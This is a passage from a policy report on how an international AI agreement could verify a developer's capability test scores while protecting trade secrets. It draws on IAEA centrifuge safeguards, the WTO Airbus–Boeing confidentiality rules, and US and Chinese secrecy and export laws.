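This would reduce the risk of theft from the international body, but it would give State X considerable control over the evidence. A government that wanted to protect its national champion could grant every request but make the office inconvenient to use. The AI agreement would need to set a deadline for access and give assessors the right to challenge a refusal.

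### The Hexapartite compromise on centrifuge plants

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion slightly by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed, so operators connect many centrifuges into a cascade, which passes the gas from one machine to the next. The same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons material, depending on how operators connect and run them.

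Inspectors outside the cascade hall can weigh the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave. But they might not detect an operator feeding in undeclared uranium, or altering the pipes to make highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% uranium-235. Plant owners did not want foreign inspectors in the hall, where they might learn how the centrifuges worked. There were two reasons to keep the design secret: to protect commercial information and to help stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

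The Hexapartite Safeguards Project produced the first model solution in the early 1980s. Australia, West Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States took part, along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker 2017) uses government documents to show that the talks were difficult even among partners. The British, Germans and Dutch developed centrifuges jointly but struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981, the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with inspectors for the plant at Almelo.

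The negotiators considered ways to avoid letting inspectors into the halls. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) examined 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures for a planned US plant and narrowed them to ten candidate strategies. In one arrangement, plant staff would carry sealed radiation detectors through the hall while the inspectors waited outside. The inspectors would have needed a way to confirm where each detector had been and whether the staff had used it properly. Gordon and colleagues considered this the most technically difficult approach and doubted it was feasible.

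The project settled on "limited frequency unannounced access". Inspectors may enter the cascade hall without warning, but only a limited number of times a year, and the operator has up to two hours to admit them. The IAEA's guide for plant designers describes unannounced inspections several times a year, alongside or instead of monthly visits. A separate agreement for each plant settles details such as which instruments inspectors use and how often (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*).

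Inside the hall, inspectors follow agreed routes that keep the sensitive technology out of view. They can see the pipes and valves between the machines and look for new connections, changes to the cascade or places where someone could remove gas. They also measure radiation and, at some plants, collect samples. Operators and governments usually forbid cameras in the hall. The agency typically keeps sensitive photographs and drawings at the plant, in an enclosure that it and the national authorities have both sealed.

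Durst and colleagues describe an instrument that further limits what inspectors learn. It is fixed to a pipe that carries the enriched gas and gives a "go/no go" reading of whether highly enriched uranium is present, without revealing how the centrifuge works.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combine what they see in an enrichment plant's cascade hall with measurements outside it. They aim to have all the uranium entering and leaving the plant available for checking, and to verify a random sample of at least 20% of it. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in natural, depleted or low enriched uranium within a year, and of 25 kg in highly enriched uranium within a month.

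Together these checks can support a conclusion that the declared uranium is still there and that the plant is not making weapons material. They are less effective at detecting secret production of ordinary reactor fuel, which a state could later enrich further. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* cites critics who pointed out that the IAEA does not verify how much each centrifuge can enrich. An operator could understate the plant's capacity and use the rest to enrich undeclared uranium.

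The IAEA has since added measures to address weaknesses in the model. In 1996, inspectors began collecting environmental samples in cascade halls. These samples can reveal traces of uranium enriched above the declared level. Some plants use an electronic "mailbox", in which the operator records each movement of material before knowing whether inspectors will come to check it. The agency also recognises that some plants could convert reactor fuel to weapons material faster than it once assumed, which leaves less time to detect this.

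### Brazil's screened centrifuges

In 2004, Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges that its navy had designed. Brazil claimed that their design, which used two magnetic bearings instead of one, gave it a commercial advantage. According to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004), Brazil said the technology had taken twenty years of research and cost one billion dollars.

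Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels. According to ANBA, Brazil's science ministry said inspectors who came in February and March 2004 could see everything except the centrifuge area. A dispute broke out after another visit in April. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil worried it could not cover the sensitive parts in the two hours before an unannounced visit. Permanent panels would solve that problem, but inspectors wanted to see more of the equipment to make sure nobody could divert uranium.

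The science minister, Eduardo Campos, said on 6 October that Brazil wanted to help the inspectors but would protect its technology, "as all countries in the world do" (Agência Brasil, *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities*, 2004). The Arms Control Association reported that inspectors saw the pipes and valves on 19 October, while panels hid other components. They returned on 16 November to confirm what Brazil had told them about its next steps.

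The two sides reached an agreement in principle later that month. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, was confident the agreement would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial interests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite describe the apparent terms. Brazil could cover the bearings in the plant's first module, a group of four cascades, but would have to redesign the casings for later modules. The IAEA would add seals, surveillance or similar measures at key points where gas entered and left the cascades. Brazil inaugurated the plant on 6 May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

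Some critics thought Brazil was asking for special treatment. Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that the agency already inspected ten other centrifuge plants. People were also suspicious because the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had recently admitted supplying centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and because Brazil itself had once had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some observers estimated that Resende could make enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year, which Brazil angrily denied.

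Others doubted that Brazil had a trade secret to protect. Squassoni and Fite mention critics who said that Urenco, the European enrichment company, had tried a similar bearing design and abandoned it as inefficient. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, Brazil was more likely hiding the origin of its centrifuges. The paper cites evidence that Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, had helped Brazil. If so, an inspector who saw the machines might recognise a European design.

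The compromise was probably adequate for the IAEA's purpose. Inspectors needed to know what the plant did with uranium, not who had invented parts such as the bearings, and they could learn most of that from the pipes and from measurements of the gas. But the screens could not reassure anyone worried about smuggled technology, and they made it harder to judge the plant's capacity. The redesign of later casings was sensible because the casings themselves then hid the secrets. The current IAEA guide likewise accepts covers only where limiting inspectors' access to the location would not protect the secret.

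### Testing Firm A's model without learning how it was made

Assessors can often establish what a model does without learning how its developer made it. A sound test score is valid regardless of the model's architecture, just as a measurement of enriched gas is valid regardless of the design of the centrifuge's bearings. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would work like a special material balance area around Firm A's model, because assessors would supply the tasks and see only the results.

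They would still need to know that they were testing the right model. Gordon and colleagues identified the same difficulty with detectors that plant staff carried through the hall. If Firm A's staff run a sealed test on another model, the result is as uninformative as a reading from a detector carried into the wrong room. Cryptographic records of the weights might solve this problem more easily for AI than seals and location devices did for centrifuges.

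Firm A's elicitation method is harder to keep secret. Centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or weapons material depending on how the operator connects and runs them. Similarly, Firm A's model scores 54% or 66% depending on how the company prompts and equips it. The method is therefore more like the pipes that connect the centrifuges, which inspectors were allowed to see under the Hexapartite approach and at Resende, than like the bearings. Firm A could cite both cases to keep its architecture secret, but a rival state could also cite them to demand access to the method.

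Unannounced visits would also be less useful for AI. An operator who has altered a cascade may struggle to restore it within two hours, and traces of highly enriched uranium may remain, but Firm A could delete a set of prompts in seconds. An AI inspectorate would do better to adapt the mailbox. Firm A would commit a cryptographic record of every evaluation before it knew which ones assessors would examine. This would make it hard to alter the 66% later, though Firm A could still leave the test out of its records.

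Another difference is that the IAEA permits a plant that could make weapons material and checks whether the plant is doing so, while a training trigger depends on what a model could do, even if nobody is using it that way. A monitor at Firm A might truthfully report that no recent run had passed 60% while a better method remained unused on an engineer's computer. The Hexapartite approach therefore shows how assessors could confirm a high score with limited access, but it does little to help them establish that a higher score is impossible.

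A test of the finished model also would not reveal where its technology came from. If Firm A had trained it on a competitor's stolen data, assessors might confirm the 66% and never discover the theft. That is acceptable if the agreement covers only capability. States that also want to police stolen technology would have to give assessors more access, which developers would have more reason to resist.

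### What the study of 24 IAEA tools recommends for AI

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for equivalents that could monitor AI development and computing power. She considered how technically difficult each would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start. She discussed three of the tools in detail. She took no position on whether the world should create an "IAEA for AI".

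| IAEA tool | Proposed AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open-source information | Public database of model releases, research, patents, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish more about computing power, safety tests and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low |

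The database scores highest because independent researchers could build it without permission from governments or developers. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day, and analysts correct the automatic labels and discard irrelevant material. Voluntary reporting depends on companies' willingness, though Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might encourage companies to report. The hardware list scores lowest because it would require a central body with the power to demand it.

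Confidentiality matters most for the hardware list. Krawec suggests that developers submit it privately, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA, because developers might be more willing to take part if the body receiving their information kept it secret. This seems right, but whether developers could rely on a promise of secrecy depends on the body that makes it, and no such body exists.

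The two more feasible tools largely avoid the trade-secret problem because they use information that is already public or that companies choose to publish. For the same reason, they would not settle a dispute over Firm A's score. A hardware list would not settle it either, because it shows how much computing power a company has, not what its models can do.

Krawec's broader recommendation is more useful here. She argues that AI verification should combine open sources, voluntary disclosures and independent checks, so that each can expose errors in the others. Suppose Firm A declares only its 54% result, but one of its engineers describes a much better prompting technique at a conference. Assessors would have grounds to ask whether the firm had tried the technique on its unreleased model, and could thereby find a secret method they would not otherwise know to request.

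### Nuclear and chemical confidentiality compared

The IAEA and the OPCW both promise to collect only the information they need and let states shield sensitive equipment. They differ more in how they share information and who controls it.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Publishes yearly conclusions about states, but few details | Does not publish a state's information without its consent |
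| Access for other states | The Board may receive specific information where safeguards require it | Every member receives the annual declarations |
| Detail of the rules | Short treaty duties, with an internal regime that the Board approves | A separate treaty annex and a long policy with three classification levels |
| Control by the state | Can keep sensitive designs at home, and must agree before the Board publishes summaries of its material | Classifies its own information and must consent to any lower classification |

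The OPCW's rules would give Firm A more certainty about how officials would handle each document. The IAEA's rules would keep Firm A's declarations from most other governments, which is probably the greater benefit for a company whose main competitors have the support of powerful governments. An AI agreement could combine the two by writing detailed handling rules into the treaty and sending developer data only to the inspectorate.

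A similar Board for the AI body would still be a problem, because State X's rivals would probably sit on it and could argue that they needed Firm A's method to judge a disputed finding. INFCIRC/153 lets the Board receive specific information when necessary, but it has no procedure for a rival state's experts to read a company's secrets under supervision. It also bars states from seeking arbitration over the Board's most serious finding, that the agency cannot verify the absence of diversion. State X would be unlikely to accept that rule for a finding that stopped its leading company from training.

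## How a rival state may examine company secrets at the WTO

Governments argue cases against each other at the WTO, and each must be able to answer the other's evidence. They may therefore need to read company secrets themselves, whereas at the OPCW and the IAEA an international staff reads them and other governments mostly see only its conclusions. When the United States and the European Union fought over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, American officials had to read Airbus's confidential data and European officials had to read Boeing's.

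### The Airbus and Boeing disputes

In 2004 the United States complained about European support for Airbus. Its main target was "launch aid", loans from France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom that Airbus had to repay in full only if the aircraft sold well. The EU brought a matching case over US support for Boeing, which included government research money and tax breaks from Washington State.

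Both complaints succeeded in part. In 2011 WTO members adopted rulings that launch aid had harmed US interests. The two sides then disputed until 2018 whether the EU had complied. In the Boeing case, the Appellate Body, which hears WTO appeals, upheld a finding that the Washington tax breaks had caused Airbus to lose sales, according to *AB upholds ruling on US government support for Boeing* (Raja, 2019).

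The panels, the small tribunals that first hear WTO cases, needed non-public company information to decide these questions. They needed Airbus's business plan to judge whether the company could have launched its A350 XWB without government loans, and details of particular sales campaigns to judge whether subsidies had caused a competitor to lose sales. According to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement DS316*, the two sides exchanged hundreds of questions and answers under special confidentiality procedures before the first panel began its work.

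The panel in the second Airbus round adopted revised rules on 12 July 2012, which it called "the most stringent and far reaching confidentiality rules ever applied" in a WTO dispute. The WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* reproduces the rules and the panel's rulings on how the parties applied them.

### Two tiers of company data

The 2012 rules divide protected data into business confidential information (BCI) and highly sensitive business information (HSBI). The government that submits the data chooses the tier.

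| | BCI | HSBI |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Disclosure could harm the company | Disclosure could cause the company exceptional harm |
| Typical contents | Price trends in index form, confidential parts of launch aid contracts | Actual prices, sales campaign records, business plans, market forecasts, production costs |
| Readers on each side | As few as possible, with no fixed limit | At most 30 government employees and 20 outside advisers |
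| Readers from other WTO members | Up to five for each member that joins the case as a third party | None |
| Storage | Locked containers at approved government and law offices | Mainly a safe at the WTO and a locked room that the data's owner controls |

Neither tier covers information that is already public. A government must also mark the other side's company data as HSBI if the data falls into a listed category, so the United States could not expose Airbus's prices by leaving them unmarked in its own brief.

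The rules also limit what can be kept secret. A government may not classify information as HSBI just because a bank has promised its client confidentiality. General legal conclusions drawn from HSBI, such as a statement that a company undercut its competitor's prices, belong to neither tier.

### Who may read the data

Each side gives the panel and the other side a list of the people who need access. An outside adviser may not be an employee, officer or agent of an aircraft manufacturer, one of its suppliers or an airline. The adviser must also be bound by an enforceable professional code that protects confidential information, or work for another adviser who is bound by one and takes responsibility.

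Boeing's engineers and in-house lawyers therefore could not read Airbus's data as outside advisers. But the rules do not treat a manufacturer's outside lawyers in the case, or consultants those lawyers hire, as its agents. The United States could name Boeing's law firm as an adviser, and the firm could read Airbus's prices as long as it did not disclose them to Boeing. This gives a government access to people who understand the industry, but it relies heavily on lawyers keeping secrets from their own client.

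Either side may object to an outside adviser, for example because of a conflict of interest, and the panel must decide within ten working days. The WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* (2018) reports that the United States provisionally objected to one of the EU's advisers during the appeal. The Appellate Body allowed the adviser to stay because it would reject a nominee only for compelling reasons.

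During the same appeal, each third-party country could name eight people to read BCI. Canada also asked for reading rooms in the third parties' capitals, but the Appellate Body refused, partly because the two sides would have had to run twelve more rooms. It also rejected China's request to let people without BCI approval attend hearing sessions on purely legal questions, because the case involved so much confidential information.

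### Locked rooms and sealed laptops

Each side kept a copy of its highly sensitive business information (HSBI) at its own diplomatic mission in the other side's capital. American readers went to the EU's delegation in Washington to see Airbus's data, and European readers went to the US mission in Brussels to see Boeing's. This let them read the data without crossing the Atlantic and without either side handing over its files. Another copy went to the WTO in Geneva for the panel and its staff. A later version of the rules, in the WTO's *United States*, added a second room for each side's data in that side's own capital.

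A reading session under the 2012 rules works as follows:

1. The reader arrives between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on a working day, leaves all recording and transmitting devices outside, and signs a log of the material viewed.
2. The reader opens the files on a sealed laptop or on a computer with no network connection. The owner chooses the laptop's security features but must let readers search and print. Nobody can edit the files on the laptop.
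3. The reader may print pages on coloured paper, but must lock them in the room's safe or destroy them at the end of the session.
4. The reader may leave with handwritten notes, or with aggregated figures produced on an offline computer. Both are for use only in the dispute.

The duty of secrecy has no end date. When the case is over, both sides must return or destroy protected documents, and the hard drives of the offline computers must be destroyed. The rules for the first Airbus round required this only if nobody appealed. An appeal followed, so the panel in the second round held that the United States could keep using the EU's old data. The 2012 rules extended the requirement to cases that are appealed.

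Requiring handwritten notes slows copying, partly by design. In the Boeing appeal, Canada asked for an offline computer and printer so that third parties could take notes on BCI more easily. According to the Appellate Body's 2019 report, the United States replied that it was appropriate for the rules to make copying large amounts of information difficult. The Appellate Body sided with Canada. That seems reasonable for BCI in a legal appeal, but a printer would be a much greater risk in a room containing Firm A's prompts.

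### Redacted versions and summaries

A government that quotes BCI in a brief must also file a version without it. It must put HSBI in a separate appendix and file a redacted version of that appendix too. Each redacted text must be "sufficient to permit a reasonable understanding of its substance". If the United States wanted to quote Airbus's data, it could ask the EU to mark which passages could appear in the redacted version. If deleting the rest would have left the text unintelligible, the EU had to write a non-confidential summary. The panel settled disagreements about whether the markings were precise enough and the summary detailed enough.

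The full appendix, which can quote secret files, is an exception to the rule that HSBI stays in the owner's room. Each side sends two copies to the other on non-rewritable discs. If keeping a copy in an HSBI room is impractical, the recipient may keep it in a locked container at one of its approved offices.

Redaction also depends on people marking the right words. The cover of USTR's *Appellee Submission of the United States of America* (2017), a redacted US brief in the Boeing appeal, is dated 10 October and has a note that the bracketing changed on 23 October. According to the WTO report, the EU had found HSBI in the version meant to contain none. The United States agreed and replaced the pages.

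### When the panel overrules a claim of secrecy

Either side may object that information does not belong in the tier its owner chose, and the panel decides. These disputes can be over small details. During the Airbus appeal, the EU wanted to protect passages in a US brief as BCI. The United States objected to the markings in eleven paragraphs, arguing that readers could already work out the information from unprotected material. The Appellate Body weighed the risks of disclosure against the parties' rights and duties and accepted the EU's markings.

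The rules are weak when a government loses a ruling on secrecy, because it can then remove the evidence. It can move information it submitted as highly sensitive business information (HSBI) to a lower tier, give up the protection altogether or withdraw the information from the case. If it withdraws the information, the panel must destroy or return it.

There is good reason to allow withdrawal, because companies would hesitate to give their governments sensitive data if a panel could later remove its protection without their consent. Withdrawing data weakens a government's case when it needs the data to prove its own argument, but could be attractive when the data helps the other side. The panel can ask for the data again, because the confidentiality rules do not limit its power to request evidence, but the rules do not let it keep what the owner has withdrawn.

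An owner may also withhold information from the start. The EU filed two documents to show that the A350 XWB was viable without launch aid, but deleted some of the figures even from the HSBI versions, which the Americans could see only under the strictest rules in the WTO's history. In 2013 the panel asked for the missing figures. The EU first wanted even stricter rules, then offered everything except certain cost and revenue data. The panel accepted this but reserved the right to ask again.

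For capability findings, a better rule would let the owner choose a lower tier but not withdraw evidence that the AI agreement requires it to provide. The panel could keep disputed material in the higher tier until it had ruled on the capability finding. Whether the panel may draw adverse inferences if a state still refuses to provide evidence is a separate question.

### State Y reads Firm A's logs

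Suppose inspectors find that Firm A's model has passed the training trigger, and State X challenges the finding before a panel with similar rules. The model passed 660 of 1,000 tasks, or 66%. State X argues that in 100 of those successes, the elicitation method gave the model hints taken from the answers. If the panel counted them as failures, the score would fall to 56%. State Y, where Firm A's competitor Firm B is based, defends the finding and wants to check the logs.

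State X would put the prompts and the model's full answers in the higher tier. The list of tasks the model passed could go in the lower tier, since it reveals little about the method. Neither tier would cover a bare statement that the score was above 60%, by analogy with the rule on legal conclusions.

State Y could then name its 30 officials and 20 advisers. Firm B's engineers could not serve as advisers, but its outside lawyers and their consultants could. An independent elicitation specialist would also qualify if a lawyer took responsibility for them. Such specialists may be hard to find because many of the people who know most about elicitation work for AI developers.

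State X would worry more about the officials. Under the WTO rules, it could object only to outside advisers, not to an employee of State Y's intelligence service or a state AI laboratory. An AI agreement should also allow objections to officials, and bar anyone who builds models or collects intelligence.

State Y's readers would go to State X's embassy in their own capital and look up the 100 disputed tasks on the sealed laptop. Suppose they find real hints in only 20. Counting those as failures leaves 640 successes, or 64%. With a margin of error of about three points, the score is still above 60%. The readers could take these totals with them, but the prompts would stay in the room.

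State Y's brief would give the count of 20 and quote the disputed prompts in an appendix on a locked disc. State X would have to mark which words could appear in the redacted version. If too few words remained, State X would have to supply a summary, stating for example that the method gave general advice on planning experiments and, in 20 tasks, part of the solution. Other states could follow the argument from this summary without learning Firm A's prompts.

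### Reading a method and running it

The reading room works in this example because the dispute is about what the logs contain. Readers can search and print the files on a sealed laptop but cannot edit them, and no laptop could run a model of this size. To find out whether the method succeeds on new tasks, State Y would need something like the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

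The volume of logs is another problem. If Firm A ran each of the 1,000 tasks five times and each run produced 50 pages of logs, there would be 250,000 pages. Ten people each reading 300 pages a day would need about four months. They could search for suspicious phrases or read a random sample, but they might miss hints in unfamiliar wording. An AI model running offline in the room could read everything, if both states trusted it and it left no copy behind.

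### What a reader cannot forget

The WTO rules allow readers to use protected data only in the dispute, but nobody can enforce that limit on what readers remember. This matters less for aircraft prices than for elicitation methods. Airbus's price in an old sales campaign is useful mainly to someone preparing a competing bid, and becomes less useful as the market changes. An engineer who has read Firm A's elicitation method could reuse the idea on another model, perhaps without realizing where it came from.

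Misuse would also be difficult to prove. In 2013 the EU accused the United States of showing secret data to an expert before he was approved, because he finished his report only six days after his approval. The United States replied that he had started earlier with non-confidential documents. The panel saw no reason to doubt this and rejected the accusation. That case at least had dates and documents to compare. If Firm B's next model improved after State Y's experts had seen Firm A's method, Firm B could say, perhaps truthfully, that its own researchers had found the same idea.

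The WTO definition of an outside adviser excludes people who work for a manufacturer, but it does not require advisers to wait before joining one. A waiting period would help. An AI agreement could bar people who read the confidential data from working on advanced models for a year or two, and compensate them, but this would make it even harder to recruit experts.

The panel could protect the method better by appointing neutral experts to read it and answer both states' questions about it. WTO rules already allow panel-appointed experts to have access. State Y would lose the chance to find a flaw that the experts missed, so it should still be able to read the logs of the disputed tasks. But the whole method is probably too easy to copy to be shown to 50 people chosen by a rival government.

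In the Airbus and Boeing cases, each side also held the other's secrets, so a government that misused them risked the same treatment. An AI dispute might lack this deterrent. The United States and China could deter each other because both have leading AI companies, but a state with no such company would have less to lose by misusing secrets.

### Why the aircraft timetable would be too slow

The panel in the second Airbus round began in April 2012 and published its report in September 2016, although the normal deadline for such a panel is 90 days. By March 2014 the two sides had named more than 150 people with access to confidential data and filed about 1,100 exhibits and 1,470 pages of main submissions. The appeal then lasted until May 2018. Over those six years, Firm A would probably have replaced its model several times.

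Confidentiality caused only some of this delay. The panel also had to assess decades of subsidies and difficult economic arguments, and the Appellate Body was short of staff. But under the security rules, small mistakes became formal disputes. In 2013 the United States delivered one disc instead of two and was late making some HSBI available in Brussels, so the panel gave the EU another 14 days to respond. In August 2017, during the Boeing appeal, a courier delivered a US appendix one day late. The Appellate Body asked for comments and shipping records, and did not accept the appendix until the end of the month.

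A panel on Firm A could work much faster because it would have to rule on one score rather than the history of an industry. States could approve readers and prepare the rooms before any dispute arose, and the panel could limit each side to the disputed tasks. It might then finish in two or three months. The agreement would still have to specify whether training continues in the meantime. Firm A gains from every delay if training continues, while State Y gains if it stops, and Firm B may then catch up even if the panel eventually rejects the finding. A short automatic pause with a fixed deadline for the ruling would limit both incentives, but only if neither state could extend the deadline by stalling.

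## When a developer's secrets become state secrets

Firm A would depend on State X to protect its data, as Boeing and Airbus depended on governments at the WTO. State X would decide which of Firm A's files inspectors may see, and its security laws might stop Firm A from showing inspectors anything.

### US and Chinese controls on company information

| Type of control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
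| Classification | Mostly covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it | Covers science and technology secrets that affect national security and interests |
| Export controls | Companies may need a licence to send listed technology abroad, or to show it to foreign nationals at home | Companies need a licence to export technologies on a restricted list, which includes some AI |
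| Espionage law | Punishes people who steal trade secrets to benefit a foreign government | Also covers documents and data related to national security and interests |
| Data for foreign authorities | No general ban on a company handing over its own data | Companies need official approval |
| Staff travel | No general limit for private AI staff | Staff who handle state secrets need approval to leave the country |

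US classification rules do not cover most private work. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) explains that the executive order on classification applied only to information that the government owned, controlled or had some part in producing. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 kept that limit. Firm A's elicitation method would normally fall outside the order, but a defence contract could bring the method under government control if Firm A developed it for that contract.

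Leading developers already do classified work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Export controls apply to certain technologies regardless of who owns them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Under such a rule, Firm A might need a licence to give foreign inspectors a copy of its weights, even if it were willing to share them.

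The US Economic Espionage Act protects companies from trade secret theft. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China. The Act would not stop Firm A from opening its own files to inspectors, but it might deter an engineer from showing them anything without the company's permission.

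Chinese companies have less freedom to share their own data. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) explains that Article 36 of the law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or enforcement authorities without official approval. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and other penalties. According to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), the rule also binds multinational companies in China. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, treats Article 36 as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from complying with foreign legal demands.

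Article 36 applies even if no foreign authority has asked for the data. Global Law Office (2021) notes that earlier drafts covered only requested data, but the final text dropped this condition. A Chinese developer that volunteered its test results would therefore need approval too.

It is unclear whether an international inspectorate counts as a foreign enforcement authority, though a cautious company would ask for approval anyway. Under Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for data according to any relevant treaties China has joined. An AI agreement could therefore specify when those authorities must approve a transfer.

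China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, applies no matter who receives the information. It has three levels of secrecy, and outsiders have little chance to challenge a classification. An elicitation method could be both a company's trade secret and a state secret, and the company's consent would then not be enough to release it.

China also restricts the knowledge AI researchers can take abroad. In 2025, The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* described travel limits on staff at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, but the outlet could not confirm whether the company or the government had ordered them. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* cites a journalist whose three unnamed sources said the aim was to prevent leaks of confidential data, including trade secrets or even state secrets.

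By May 2026 the restrictions had spread. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* relays a Bloomberg report that senior researchers at several private companies had to give their passports to their employers, for the stated reason that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. These researchers could not easily travel to a hearing abroad to explain a disputed score, so assessors would have to visit them, probably with officials present.

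DeepSeek is a private company that has become a national champion. Xi Jinping's administration has called it a "national treasure", according to NDTV. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, which foreign assessors can then test without permission, so the travel limits matter more for unreleased models and for methods that only its engineers know.

### Nuclear information restricted from birth

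The strictest US rule concerns nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, defines "restricted data" as all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or using that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only information that the government has removed from the category. Lawyers call restricted data "born classified" because the restriction applies from the moment someone creates the information, even in a private laboratory.

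The government defended this doctrine in 1979, when it tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A column in the New York Law Journal quotes the government's argument that secret information in the article remained Restricted Data even if it was Morland's original work. A judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine.

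The government has rarely applied this power to private work. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified privately generated information about a new way to enrich uranium. According to Secrecy News, the department had not used the Atomic Energy Act this way for more than twenty years.

The doctrine could already affect some AI tests. *10 C.F.R. Subpart B* applies the government's procedures for identifying Restricted Data to anyone who might generate it. If Firm A tested whether its model could help design a nuclear weapon, a correct answer might be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. If so, Firm A could not show that answer to foreign inspectors. Its results on the agreed AI research tasks would not normally raise this problem.

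Congress could create a similar category for advanced AI methods, but it would probably work badly. The first Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946, also made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. But private companies in several countries develop elicitation methods, and a researcher may find a better one by changing a few sentences in a prompt. People could break the law without realising they had discovered anything secret, while researchers in State Y remained free to publish the same idea.

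### What State X could do with Firm A's files

State X has a reason to over-protect Firm A, its national champion. Suppose it gives Firm A a small defence contract to improve the elicitation method, then classifies the method and every test that used it. Inspectors would see the 54% score from the default setup but not the 66% score from the classified method. If their own method reached only 57%, they would have no result above the training trigger, and Firm A could keep training.

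This tactic would be hard to expose, because the method might really have military uses. State X could also wait to see the score before deciding whether to classify the test. A government that shared low scores and classified high ones would make its companies look less capable than they were, even if every document it supplied was genuine.

State X might instead give up Firm A's secrets for diplomatic gain. It could offer State Y's experts unusually wide access to the elicitation method in return for lower tariffs or more chip sales. Firm A would then lose its lead over Firm B, and neither TRIPS nor a claim for compensation could restore that lead.

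The US Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, also lets it demand information from companies under Section 705. A company can ask for confidential treatment, but the president may still disclose the information after determining that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. A president could try to use that power to support an AI agreement, though a company would probably challenge the disclosure in court.

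State X could also sacrifice Firm A's interests without disclosing anything. If only states can challenge a capability finding, State X could accept one that Firm A believed was wrong. This would be especially tempting if State X had another leading developer that would gain if Firm A halted.

Firm A might also want to cooperate when State X does not. It may believe that Firm B's model is just as capable and that an honest finding on both would stop a dangerous race, or it may want to disprove a rumour that its own model has reached 80%. Suppose it offers inspectors the full logs behind its 66%, and State X forbids the transfer.

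Under a law like Article 36, Firm A could not send the logs even voluntarily. A fine of $700,000 might not deter a large developer, but the risk of losing business licences or having managers prosecuted for revealing state secrets probably would. Firm A might not even be able to tell inspectors that the logs existed, and the inspectors might then blame the company for the incomplete file. Whom the missing logs should count against when a state blocks disclosure is a separate question, but the inspectors would at least need to know who had blocked it.

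### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government and its leading developer can also come into open conflict. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Eight months later it declared the company a supply chain risk.

The dispute was over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's model. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

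Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department later ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

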